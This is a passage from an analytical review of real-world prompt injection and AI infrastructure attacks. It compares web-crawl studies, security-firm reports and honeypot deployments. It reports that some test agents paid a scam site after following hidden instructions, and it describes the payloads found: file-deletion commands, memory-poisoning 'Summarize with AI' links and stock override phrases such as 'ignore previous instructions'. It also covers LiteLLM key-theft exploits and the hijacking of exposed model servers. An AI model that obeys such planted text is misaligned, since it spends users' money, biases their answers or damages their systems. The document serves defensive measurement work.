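In April 2026 the security firm Forcepoint published a smaller collection from its own telemetry. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten pages the firm found by searching for stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and "if you are an LLM". The method is simple but favours clumsy attacks, since attackers use look-alike letters and encodings to evade this kind of search.

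It also produces false hits, because people who write about security quote the same phrases. Sewani says an analyst has to check whether the page hides the phrase, and whether the phrase is an instruction to an AI system or only an example. He adds that this is hard to do at scale. Unit 42's own article opens with a note telling AI agents to treat it as educational and ignore the commands in it, so a scanner that skips these checks might list the article too.

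Several of the payloads would be dangerous if an agent obeyed them. One is an instruction to delete what may be a backup directory. Another uses a fake security assessment to send an agent to a site's administration page, and a third puts a donation link in the page's metadata. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several others as seemingly "fairly innocuous". One of these instructs AI summarisers to credit the page's author, suggest hiring him and keep inserting the word "cows".

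Sewani tends to choose the more sinister reading. One page has instructions for the assistant to provide a secret API key (a password used by software) and not to reveal "the flag". In security competitions, the flag is the hidden string that players have to find, so the page may be part of a puzzle. Another payload imitates an internal Anthropic control code to make a model refuse to answer, and its label in the page's code includes the words "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label is there to reassure anyone who inspects the code, but a joke by the site owner would explain it at least as well.

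Forcepoint and Unit 42 both examined the page with the $5,000 order but labelled it differently. Sewani records the hiding place as an HTML comment, a note in the code that browsers do not display, while Unit 42 records it as CSS rendering suppression. Unit 42's ten delivery methods include no class for comments, so its analysts probably used the nearest one. This omission matters because four of Sewani's ten payloads were in comments.

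"Denial of service" is likely to cause more confusion. Sewani uses the term when a page makes an assistant refuse to answer. Unit 42 calls that "access restriction" and rates it medium. It uses "denial of service" for attempts to crash the host, which it rates critical. Adding up the two firms' figures by label would therefore count refusals to answer together with attempted crashes.

One of Sewani's payloads appeared to be a template that several sites share. He suggests it may be a harmless probe that shows attackers which AI systems obey before they try something worse, and he takes the sharing as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues likewise traced most of the instructions in their crawl to a small set of templates. But people copying a joke or trick from one another could produce the same pattern. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold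 in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google, which published its survey in the same week, found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Sewani gives no evidence that any agent obeyed any of the ten payloads. Yet in his conclusion he describes every case as ending when "a real-world action executes", and Forcepoint calls the payloads "working attacks" on a later page.

### A campaign behind one of the cases

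Another of Unit 42's twelve cases is a shop page with an off-screen instruction to buy a pair of running shoes. In mid-2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* connected the site to nine others through a GitHub account with ten repositories, each containing a link to a similar site. Unit 42's classes have no place to record connections between sites.

Zscaler, another security firm, analysed one of the ten sites. The site poses as documentation for a Python library, and the scammers filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with an installation error would find it. In hidden text and metadata, they tell the agent that buying a $3 licence key will fix the error. The page provides a card checkout and code for paying in cryptocurrency, and displays a fake key after payment. Human visitors also see the payment options, so the scam does not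 depend on AI agents.

The researchers built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on the page with 26 models. Four paid. They also tested a site from a second campaign, which impersonates a cryptocurrency tracker and instructs AI systems to rank it first. No model accepted the fake site when the genuine one was available for comparison. One model accepted it when it appeared among other web sources, and another accepted it when it was the only source.

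Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact", which overstates them, because the agent was the firm's own and no real money was at risk. The criminals' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page asks for, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. The payments are therefore not evidence that an AI agent has lost anyone money.

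### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) described a promotional attack that needs only one click. Many AI assistants accept links that open a conversation with a prompt already filled in. A company puts such a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations.

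Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All 31 were real businesses, one of them a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including one that creates the links and a software package that adds the buttons to a site. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to make a site more visible in AI answers.

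This is an attack under the definition used here, because it biases a user's assistant without the user's knowledge, though the businesses may see it as marketing. Ordinary companies are now attempting memory poisoning, which Kasabji had described as mainly something researchers had demonstrated. Microsoft found, however, that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

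The technique falls somewhere between the usual classes of direct and indirect prompt injection, because the attacker writes the instruction but the user's click submits it. Microsoft used labels from ATT&CK and ATLAS for the three parts of the attack: the malicious link, the prompt injection and the poisoned memory. Unit 42's taxonomy would capture less of the attack, because none of its classes covers an instruction that persists after the conversation ends.

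Microsoft states the period and what it counted, so its numbers are easier to interpret than Unit 42's. It doesn't state how many links it reviewed or how many people clicked. But it gives customers a query that lists which of their users clicked such a link, so some of its products record when an assistant probably received the instruction. Adding up those clicks across customers would provide a rare measurement of how often assistants encounter such instructions.

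Summaries can misreport even clear numbers. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) described the 50 prompts as "over 50 companies".

### Counting organisations and CVs

The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) reported in February that attackers had injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations during the previous year. This count is closer to a measure of actual encounters between AI tools and attacks than a count of poisoned web pages is, though it does not show what the tools did with the prompts. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described a campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes, a form of abuse that a scan of web pages would not detect.

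Hiring platforms hold every CV that applicants submit, so they can supply the denominator that the security firms leave out. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) covers 196,682 CVs in two data sets. Its detector flagged 2,030 as containing hidden injections, 1.19 per cent of one set and 0.91 per cent of the other. In validation, 86.1 per cent of the flagged files were genuine cases. The researchers still regard 1 per cent as a conservative lower bound. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* adds that the practice is growing quickly as tutorials and templates spread.

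The law firm Mintz (2026), summarising the study, says that more than 90 per cent of the content applicants hid was planted data, with no command to the AI system. Such data can still mislead a screening tool, so it may well count as an attack, but it is not a prompt injection in the strict sense. If Mintz's figure applies to the flagged CVs, fewer than about one CV in a thousand contained a hidden command.

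## Searches of the public web for planted instructions

Unit 42 did not report how many pages its products checked. Researchers who search an archived copy of the web can report their total, because they know how many pages they started with. Google and Khodayari's team both published such searches in 2026, using Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages each month.

### Google's three-stage search

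Google ran its search on Common Crawl's monthly snapshots, each of which holds 2 to 3 billion pages, and narrowed the results in three stages:

1. Software looked for well-known injection wording, such as "if you are an AI" or "ignore" followed by "instructions".
2. Gemini, Google's language model, read the matching pages. It classified the intent of the suspicious text and judged whether the text belonged to the document or looked out of place.
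3. People reviewed the classified results.

The later stages were necessary because most of the early matches were false hits in texts about prompt injection, a problem Sewani also met. The second stage uses a model to look for planted instructions, and Khodayari and colleagues point out that such instructions can also mislead any detector of this kind. Human reviewers can correct a false alarm, but they may never see a page that the model has wrongly cleared.

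Google put most of the instructions it found into six categories. Harmless pranks include instructions to change an assistant's tone. Helpful guidance consists of requests to add context to AI summaries. Search engine optimisation is meant to make assistants recommend the author's business over others, and one example was so intricate that Google thinks an automated marketing tool generated it. Deterrence is meant to keep AI agents away from a site. The last two categories, which Google calls malicious, are exfiltration (the theft of data) and destruction, such as a command to delete every file on the user's machine.

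Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32 per cent more cases in the malicious categories in February 2026 than in November 2025. If that rate continued, the number would triple in a year. However, Google gives no underlying counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't make clear whether it adjusted for the size of each snapshot. A snapshot of 3 billion pages is 50 per cent larger than one of 2 billion, and that difference alone could produce a rise of this size.

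The finding that the attacks were unsophisticated is better supported, since Google describes what it looked for and did not find. Google saw no significant use of the advanced prompts for stealing data that security researchers had published in 2025. Its example of exfiltration was a site author's experiment. Most of the planted instructions, even the destructive commands, seemed to come from individuals running experiments or playing pranks. Google still expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are automating their work.

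### Matching 3,963 phrases in one reading

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 indicator phrases. They used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which finds all the phrases in a single reading of the collection, rather than one reading per phrase.

The algorithm first merges the phrases into a tree, where phrases with the same opening share a branch. "Ignore all previous" and "ignore all prior", for example, separate only after "ignore all pr". The program then goes through the page one character at a time and follows the matching branch. If the next character fits no branch, the program follows a stored link to the longest part of the text just read that could also start another phrase, and continues from there without rereading the page.

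The running time is proportional to *n* + *m* + *z*, where *n* is the length of the text, *m* is the combined length of the phrases and *z* is the number of matches. Because the text is so long, a thousand extra phrases would add almost nothing to the running time.

The search produced 31,206 matches. The team then applied six validation rules to separate actual injections from other uses of the same words, and 15,387 matches passed. The other 50.7 per cent were false matches, so a security product that blocked pages on a phrase match alone would be wrong about half the time.

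The total also includes instructions found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines that index internet servers and their responses. The team used them to find more examples to study. Because those searches were targeted, only the Common Crawl results are suitable for estimating how common the instructions are.

### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages, or about one in 124,000. An agent that read 100 randomly chosen pages a day would take about three and a half years on average to encounter one. These figures suggest that planted instructions are still rare, although Help Net Security described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents.

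At the same rate, each of Google's snapshots would contain roughly 16,000 to 24,000 such pages. Google published no total to compare with this.

Real agents don't choose pages at random, so the team compared its results with a ranking of websites by popularity. Planted instructions were less common among the top 10,000 sites and much more common beyond the top 100,000. Rates were elevated even among some of the more popular sites for job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services, but low for banking and air travel. An agent that applies for jobs will therefore probably encounter planted instructions more often than one that books flights.

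The rate also depends on whether researchers count pages or hosts (a host is, roughly, one website's address). The 15,387 instructions came from 11,722 pages on 2,042 hosts. If all those hosts had come from Common Crawl, which covered 24.8 million hosts, the rate would be 82 per million, ten times the rate for pages. The rate for hosts is higher because the average host in the crawl has about 48 pages, and an instruction on any of them counts the whole host.

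Counting hosts instead of instructions can reverse a ranking. Many site operators put their instructions in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. A header named "X-AI" carried 6,535 instructions, about six times as many as the 1,022 in "X-LLM", but X-AI appeared on 572 hosts and X-LLM on 1,017. Host counts are better for measuring how many site operators have adopted a practice, while page counts are better for estimating what a crawler will encounter.

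A few hosts can also account for most of the instructions in a class. The team found 542 instructions telling AI systems to cite a particular source, all from two hosts. Sixteen hosts had more than 100 instructions each, although 68 per cent of hosts had only one.

### What the instructions ask for

To classify the instructions, the team used a small language model that turned each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A clustering program grouped instructions with similar lists, and two researchers labelled each group with its objectives and likely targets. An instruction could have several labels, so the rows below overlap.

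| Objective | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| System disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random or endlessly repeated text |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not reuse this profile or train on this text |
| AI bot identification | 3,096 | 245 | Include a set phrase in the reply |
| Generic override | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore earlier instructions, for no clear purpose |
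| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend, cite or praise this page |
| Data exfiltration | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or a secret |

Requests for garbage account for 8,469 of the disruptive instructions, or 55 per cent of the whole collection. The main targets are crawlers and scrapers, which collect web pages in bulk. Reputation manipulation mostly targets AI search and summary tools. Attempts to extract data or run commands mainly target customer support agents. These attempts are rare, but the agents may have access to customer records and payment systems, so a single success could do more harm than thousands of spoiled scrapes.

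The wording is much less varied than the objectives. The team standardised the instructions by removing punctuation and capitals and replacing numbers and random strings with placeholders. It then grouped those whose main words overlapped by more than 75 per cent. This produced 363 templates, of which 54 account for 95 per cent of the cases. The most common template appears 3,504 times, and 144 appear only once.

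Khodayari and colleagues conclude that defenders can gain a lot by concentrating on the common templates. They also found "task override", wording that tells the model to drop its current task, in 99 per cent of the instructions, and they advise detecting it. Both results depend partly on the search method. Searching with a list of known override phrases will mostly find instructions that use those phrases, and an attacker who has read the list can choose different words.

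Filters for the 54 templates would still be easy to build and worth having, but they would mainly benefit companies that scrape websites, because so much of the collection targets scrapers. They would do less to protect an agent with access to a bank account.

### Who plants them, and how long they stay

Site operators are responsible for 80.6 per cent of the Common Crawl cases and 78.4 per cent of the cases in all three sources together. Of the combined total, another 20.1 per cent are in content hosted on other companies' platforms, and only 1.4 per cent, or about 215 instructions, are in contributions from users. This last group includes the poisoned comments and reviews on respectable sites that are a common worry about indirect prompt injection. The real number is probably higher, because Common Crawl leaves out most social media.

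To find out how long the instructions stay in place, the team looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93.1 per cent already contained an injection. The share was 77.3 per cent at six months and 65.8 per cent at a year.

Khodayari and colleagues call the instructions "highly durable", but these figures give the ages only of instructions still present in October 2025. An instruction planted in January and deleted in June would not appear, so the method favours long-lived ones. But the team also found that 34 per cent of the instructions in ordinary page elements (1,583 of 4,608) were gone by January 2026, usually because listings had expired, forms had been altered or content had been deleted. Instructions in server headers may last longer, since they are part of a site's configuration and do not disappear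 with a listing. A firm that blocks pages based on an old crawl should check them again after a few months.

### How much of the text is visible

About 70 per cent of the instructions are in parts of a response that browsers don't display, such as headers, comments in the code and structured data for search engines. Headers alone contain 7,887 of the instructions, or 51 per cent, and these cannot reach an agent that receives only the text extracted from a page.

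For the rest, the team opened the pages in an automated browser in January 2026, waited 30 seconds and checked whether a person could see the text. They found 2,703 hidden instructions and 236 visible ones. The visible ones make up 1.5 per cent of the whole collection, compared with 37.8 per cent in Unit 42's telemetry.

Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. Unit 42's list of delivery methods has no class for headers, and excluding headers from the crawl doubles the share of visible instructions to 3.1 per cent. Among instructions in ordinary page elements that the team could still check, the share is 8 per cent. On the extreme assumption that all 1,583 vanished instructions were visible, the share for page elements would rise to about 40 per cent.

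The studies also seem to define "visible" differently. Khodayari and colleagues count text as hidden if its contrast with the background is below 4.5 to 1, the usual accessibility minimum, although many people can still read text below that ratio. They also count text as hidden if it is outside the visible area of the browser window, which they found on 131 of the 139 hosts with hidden text.

If the team applied that test without scrolling down, it would have counted most page footers as hidden. Both of Unit 42's published examples of visible text are in footers, while footers hold no more than 1.3 per cent of the visible instructions in the crawl. This is probably an important reason for the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because the hidden instructions in the crawl met about three of the conditions on average, which suggests that most authors hid them deliberately.

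Neither study's percentage is therefore a reliable estimate for the web as a whole.

### A prank or a critical attack

The three studies often found the same kinds of text. Unit 42's published cases and the crawl share at least one sentence, a request to print "cabbage" five million times. The table shows where some common instructions would fall in each study's classes. Where a study published no matching example, the placement is based on its definitions.

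| Instruction | Google | Khodayari and colleagues | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a word millions of times | Harmless prank | System disruption (offensive) | Minor resource exhaustion (low) |
| Delete all files | Destruction (malicious) | System disruption (offensive) | Data destruction (critical) |
| Give my business only good reviews | Search engine optimisation | Reputation manipulation (offensive) | Review manipulation (medium) |
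| Do not read or reuse this page | Deterrence | Data protection (defensive) | Benign anti-scraping (low) |
| Reveal your system prompt | Exfiltration (malicious) | Data exfiltration (offensive) | System prompt leakage (critical) |

The sources disagree most about instructions to delete everything. Unit 42 rates them only by the damage they could do. Google considers the simple version unlikely to work and suspects that most people who write such instructions are experimenting or joking. Khodayari and colleagues treat these commands as a severe but infrequent form of disruption. However, they classify one text as data protection because it forbids AI training before telling the model to delete itself.

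Unit 42's rating is the better guide for a company deploying an agent that can run commands without asking for approval, regardless of why the instructions were planted. Google's reading of the evidence is more useful for judging whether organised criminals have taken up the technique.

The studies also differ on how common these commands are. Data destruction makes up 14.2 per cent of Unit 42's detections. The nearest class in the crawl, command injection, has 157 instructions on 24 hosts, about 1 per cent of both the instructions and the hosts. Adding the 263 instructions that tell a model to alter itself, for example by deleting its training data, raises the share of instructions to at most 2.7 per cent. Different labels are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the two samples must differ a good deal.

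### Whether defensive instructions are attacks

Under the definition used here, a planted instruction can be an attack even when its motive is protective, as with Alibaba Cloud's countermeasure. Site owners can reasonably object that they did not invite the scraper, that they are protecting their own work or their users' profiles, and that their text does nothing unless someone feeds it to a model. The established way to turn crawlers away is a robots.txt file, which crawlers can ignore. Khodayari and colleagues take neither side, and suggest that the web needs better machine-readable ways for owners to state and enforce their terms.

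But text that spoils a scraper's data set will also spoil the summary that an ordinary visitor has asked an assistant to write. One of Sewani's ten pages contains a hidden statement that the copyright owner forbids any response about the page, along with an instruction for the assistant to write a poem about corn. Sewani describes this as an attack that exploits the model's respect for copyright. Khodayari and colleagues would probably classify it as data protection. It may well be both, and its effect on the visitor is the same under either classification.

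Google's "deterrence" class includes both simple access rules, such as requests not to crawl a site, and attacks, such as a link that leads AI readers to a page of endless text.

Bot identification is harder to classify. The team found 2,499 instructions of the "if you are an AI, include this phrase" type, in places such as job applications, forums and account sign-up forms. If an applicant's agent obeys, it reveals that the applicant used AI. This is against the applicant's interests, so the instruction meets the definition of an attack, though an employer that has asked for applications written by people would see it as a fair check. The harm is limited to revealing something the employer could have asked about openly. A report should count these cases separately.

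The number of hosts counted as attackers depends heavily on the rule used. If every request for disruption counts as an attack, whatever its purpose, the total is at least 1,864 of the 2,042 hosts. Excluding hosts with a data protection label leaves at most 247, some of which may only be checking for bots.

### What phrase searches miss

Khodayari and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on explicit, text-based injections. Much of what it leaves out is on pages that aren't in Common Crawl. The archive skips pages behind a login, including most social media, and sites whose owners ask crawlers to stay away. Owners who object to scraping are likely to make that request, so the crawl may miss many of the sites most likely to contain defensive instructions.

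The crawl also couldn't reach private messages and files. In a separate post on its defences, Google lists emails, documents and calendar invitations as possible carriers. This gap can be large, as CVs show: the crawl found 48 instructions promoting job candidates in 1.2 billion pages and the additional server data, while up to about 200 of the fewer than 200,000 CVs in the hiring-platform study described earlier may have contained an actual command.

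Even on pages it can reach, the search depends on familiar wording. It can miss instructions in other languages, encoded text or images, as well as attacks that never tell the model to ignore anything. For example, the fake documentation page that Zscaler analysed presented a purchase as ordinary technical advice, so it needed no override phrase.

A careful attacker can also show the instruction only to visitors that look like AI agents and give Common Crawl a clean page. The low sophistication that Google reports is therefore partly a result of how it searched. The finding is still evidence that advanced attacks are not common, since Google saw little use even of published techniques, but it is much weaker evidence about attackers who design their pages to avoid detection.

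Khodayari and colleagues suggest that future searches could look for signs other than wording, such as X-AI headers, false administrator markers and hidden text. This would catch some instructions with unfamiliar wording but also create new false alarms. Many sites hide text to provide labels for screen readers, and one of Sewani's pages used the same method to conceal its instruction.

The team has published its collection of instructions and labels without the page addresses, to avoid singling out the pages' owners. Researchers can apply for the full data. Other firms can use the public version to test their detectors on real wording, but not to identify sites to block. The team also shared the instructions directly with model providers and with Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which sell filters for AI systems.

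## Decoy AI systems that record attackers

To record attacks sent straight to a server, security firms and universities run honeypots that look like exposed AI services. A web crawl cannot find these attacks because they leave no trace on the public web. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so everyone who connects is at least exploring.

Decoys most often imitate Ollama, a free program that runs language models on the owner's machine and answers requests over a network. Ollama has no built-in login. It accepts only local connections by default, but many owners open it to the internet. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, put the number of publicly exposed Ollama servers at nearly 20,000. *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, an early study by GreyNoise, a firm that monitors internet scanning, also used Ollama decoys. Other decoys imitate LiteLLM, a gateway that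 passes requests to commercial models from several suppliers and therefore holds access keys for all of them.

### A convincing server with no model

Elzer and colleagues built a decoy called Ollure that has no model behind it, which saves money and gives an intruder nothing to take over. The simpler of its two versions returns fixed replies in the correct format. The fuller version keeps each visitor's session until 30 minutes pass without a request, so a model that a visitor "downloads" appears on that visitor's list. It can also do sums and repeat words, because early visitors kept asking for this. Ollure waits as long as real software would before replying, because an instant reply would reveal the decoy. If a visitor asks for a model that is not in memory, it simulates loading the model for over 50 seconds.

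*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) extends the idea to 14 services, including imitations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial interfaces. The decoy picks each answer from a prepared pool, with 40 to 60 versions for requests that a model would normally complete. It logs what a request would have done without carrying it out. Hammouchi and Lenzini decided against using a real model partly because visitors could then jailbreak the honeypot itself. The operating system also stops the decoy from opening outside connections, so a bug could not turn it into a relay for attacks on other people.

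Even the logging can go wrong. A common way of packaging server software replaces every visitor's address with the same internal one and raises no error, so the records look complete but can't be used to tell visitors apart.

The cloud security firm Wiz evidently lets some attacks on its decoys continue, since its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, published in August 2026, describes the programs that intruders started and the cryptocurrency miners they installed. A decoy of this kind records later stages of an attack but puts others at more risk. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, from Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security firm, describes the same trade-off, in which attackers can use a permissive decoy to attack other targets, but owners learn very little from an obviously fake one.

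The studies differ a good deal in scale and in what they publish:

| Study | Period | Decoys | Traffic reported | Material released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | Ollama | 91,403 sessions | Indicators and a written report |
| Zenity Labs | Reconnaissance from 22 February to 3 June 2026 | Model servers, gateways and agents in several clouds and regions | About 60,000 liveness and version checks; about 31,000 reads of model lists; nearly 10,000 attack attempts | Indicators and sample requests |
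| Wiz | 90 days | LiteLLM, Ollama, Langflow and other AI services | No totals | Indicators and sample code |
| Elzer and colleagues | 84 days, to 20 September 2026 | Four Ollama decoys, two in a Frankfurt cloud and two on a university network | 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses | Code, and data with disguised addresses |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 14 services on one server | 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses | Code |

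### Separating scanners from attackers

Search engines such as Shodan and Censys routinely contact servers across the internet, and so do academic projects. In the InferD deployment, 71 per cent of source addresses sent one request and never returned. Counting every visit as an attack would therefore greatly overstate the number of attacks.

One of the two campaigns GreyNoise recorded came from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries. It tried to make servers contact an outside address, which would prove the servers had a particular flaw. Nearly all the requests shared a technical fingerprint, a pattern in how a program formats its web traffic, so they probably came from the same tool. They also used a public callback service that security testers use. GreyNoise concluded that the senders were probably researchers or bug bounty hunters.

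In the other campaign, two addresses asked more than 73 models trivial questions, such as how many states the United States has. The requests themselves were harmless, but the addresses had a history of trying to exploit over 200 flaws in other software. Based on that history, GreyNoise judged that a professional was building a list of targets. The two addresses produced 80,469 sessions in eleven days, or 88 per cent of the study's total.

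Zenity uses address history less consistently. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* treats the reconnaissance traffic it reports as probably malicious, partly because nine of the ten busiest addresses already had bad marks on VirusTotal, a service that collects security verdicts. Yet Zenity Labs (2026), writing about hijacked servers, argues that three addresses deserve extra scrutiny because they had *no* bad marks there. If bad and clean records both count as suspicious, the check cannot distinguish attackers from other visitors, even though a clean record may well mean that nobody has caught the attacker yet.

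A language model can also sort the traffic. Elzer and colleagues describe HIVE-AI, a honeypot project that used one to analyse the 16,682 requests it collected from 1,229 addresses at a single site in 20 days. Its developers had to protect the model from indirect prompt injection.

### Mostly an inventory

About 79 per cent of the requests to Ollure were only for the software's version or details of its models. In the InferD deployment, 64 per cent of requests were for the model list or the server's front page. Visitors want to know whether a server is running and what it runs before they decide whether to continue.

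A few machines can account for a large share of these totals. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single Ollure decoy, more than a fifth of everything the four decoys received. In Zenity's data, two automated sources together sent roughly 44,000 greetings. One of them sent "Hi" to each of eight models 2,619 times.

Request counts are also a poor guide to how well a decoy works. Ollure's simpler decoys received 203,303 requests and the fuller ones 87,584, though each kind received requests from about 1,800 addresses. Elzer and colleagues connect the difference to automated retries. Programs may have kept querying the less convincing decoys to get a better answer.

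Counting addresses avoids some of this distortion, but one operator can use many addresses. Only 8 per cent of Ollure's visitors contacted all four decoys, which could mean that few people scan the whole internet for Ollama or that those who do split the scanning across many machines.

### Flaws in the software around the model

Much of the more serious activity exploits ordinary software flaws rather than trying to manipulate a model. LiteLLM, for example, lets an administrator test a connection to a new tool server, and the test runs whatever program the request names. Wiz saw attackers name a script that downloaded and ran a cryptocurrency miner, then replied like a real tool server so that the test appeared to succeed. A separate flaw let visitors into the gateway with any access token, even a single character. Wiz adds that outside researchers have linked a ransomware group to attacks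 that combine the connection-test flaw with another, so attackers' interest in it extends beyond decoys.

Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded attacks on the same connection test. Three IP addresses sent 601 requests carrying a program that searches for credentials. It checks about 80 names under which companies commonly store keys, reads configuration files, and uses the server's identity to reach password stores in the cloud. It puts the stolen keys in the description of a made-up tool and returns them in the reply to the attacker's request. A company that watches only for suspicious outgoing connections would miss the theft. Wiz saw attackers retrieve the output of their commands the same way.

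The InferD decoy never ran the program, so this account comes from reading the program's code. The researchers caught two versions, three days apart. Somebody was evidently developing the program, because the second version contained everything in the first plus functions for Microsoft's cloud and for Kubernetes, which manages groups of servers.

In some of the break-ins Wiz recorded, the attackers were also familiar with AI software. They took LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory because no file on the decoy contained it. One intruder hid a miner in a folder named after Claude Code's settings folder, which an administrator might overlook.

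Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts, a total that must exclude most of the reconnaissance. Almost 3,000 of the attempts tried to make LiteLLM send its master key and its model providers' keys to a server the attacker controlled.

Ollure recorded 3,983 attempts to download, create, upload or delete models. Most were plain downloads or tests of whether the server would allow one, but in 55 cases the "model name" was a path to a file such as a password list or cloud credentials. Other visitors put instructions to install mining software into a new model's configuration. Standard security measures would deal with nearly all of this.

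### Free computing power

Some visitors to decoys only want a free model. Zenity Labs reports that in March 2026 an operator sent one of its Ollama decoys a 140,000-character prompt containing the full instructions for Strix, an AI agent that probes websites for weaknesses. The operator directed the agent at a French auction site, and repeated retry commands suggest that a person was steering it. Zenity says its sensors blocked the attempt in time.

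This is an attack on an AI system because it uses the server against its owner's interests and at the owner's expense. It also uses AI to attack the auction site. It requires no software flaw, since the operator only has to enter the exposed server's address in the agent's settings. An agent used this way resends its instructions, tools and conversation with every request, so the honeypot's log contained the entire plan, including the target.

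Zenity found other users who used its decoys as a free service. One group routed the work of five cooperating agents through a decoy after it ran out of paid credit.

Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use Ollure to attack third parties. This is weak evidence against Zenity's finding, because a decoy that returns canned replies cannot drive an agent, and a hijacker would probably give up after the opening greeting. Ollure's visitors made 501 requests to download models altered to stop them refusing harmful tasks, but only 19 prompts asked for harmful content.

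### Attacks on the model's behaviour

There is less evidence of attacks on the model itself. Wiz reports what it calls blind prompt injection, in which the attacker prompts an agent to run a command that looks up an internet address the attacker controls. The attacker can tell from the lookup that the agent ran the command, even if the agent's reply reveals nothing. Wiz says that successful sessions ended with a miner on the decoy.

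If Wiz is right, this is rare field evidence that agents obeyed a direct prompt injection and that the attack would have caused damage on a real server. Wiz's explanation is plausible for the agent frameworks, but it remains an inference because Wiz has none of the prompts. It reconstructed one from the programs that started on its decoys and from published attack guides. Node-RED, one of the four products Wiz names, is a general automation tool that can run commands without a language model, so an intruder there may not have needed a prompt.

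Ollure did store the prompts it received. Of the 55,835 requests to its two text-generating interfaces, about 57 per cent were arithmetic questions. Another 4,148 were questions about the model or the system it ran on. In some of these, the sender tried to extract passwords or the operator's instructions by using role-play or telling the model to ignore earlier instructions. Elzer and colleagues sometimes read malice into trivial prompts. They cite one in French as an attempt to evade safety filters by switching languages, but it is a request for the link to a "rickroll", an internet prank.

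Another group of visitors tried to change what the model would tell other people. In twenty-seven requests, they tried to install a message asking users for a bitcoin donation. Five other requests used the name "Drakonchik", a persona with a soul that was to recruit students to a "sovereign" AI institute. These attackers used an unprotected administrative interface to write the model's instructions themselves, rather than trying to talk it out of existing ones. On a real server, every later user would have used the altered model.

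The researchers found no indirect prompt injection, which is unsurprising because Ollure does not read web pages or email. Web crawls can detect site owners trying to disrupt scrapers or promote themselves, but they miss the people honeypots record, who are looking for keys, mining capacity and free models. A company therefore cannot conclude that planted instructions are rare because they are missing from honeypot data, or that key theft is rare because it is missing from crawl data.

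Elzer and colleagues also report attempts in nine of OWASP's ten categories for language-model applications. As with MITRE's "Realized" label, a single request is enough for a category to count.

### From disclosure to exploit

Honeypots are unusually useful for dating the steps of a campaign. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* traces one from the start. LiteLLM lets administrators test their own filtering code, and a flaw allowed that code to escape its restrictions and take over the server. The flaw became public on 10 April 2026. On 15 April, the day LiteLLM's developers released a fix, Zenity's decoys received 520 identical requests that checked whether a guessed key worked and whether the server would run submitted code. Code that could steal keys or run commands came from other addresses in May.

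Eight addresses sent 569 requests in total, trying 47 different keys, all defaults or obvious guesses. Zenity tested the captured code on a vulnerable copy of LiteLLM that held a planted secret. One sample returned the secret and another executed its command.

Zenity summarises this as exploitation within five days of disclosure. That is accurate for the first probes, but the working exploits reached the decoys at least three weeks after disclosure, and an owner who installed the April fix promptly would have been protected against them. Attackers may have used them elsewhere sooner, since a honeypot can only date the attacks that reach it. Zenity's post *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* claims exploitation within one day for several flaws, but it names only two, this one and another from 2024, and neither fits the claim.

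### What decoys miss

Honeypots mostly record opportunists who try every server they can find, because an attacker who wants the customer records behind a particular bank's assistant has no reason to visit an anonymous server. Honeypots also have no real users or customer data, so they cannot measure harm.

Capable attackers may recognise a decoy and leave. The signs include replies that come too fast, answers that repeat, and outside callbacks that never arrive because the decoy does not run anything it is sent. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy cannot reason, which they accept because they expect only a small minority of traffic to test for reasoning. More than half of the prompts in Ollure's logs were sums with a checkable answer, which casts doubt on this expectation. Many of these prompts may have come from a few programs that never checked the reply, but the test is evidently common and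 takes almost no effort.

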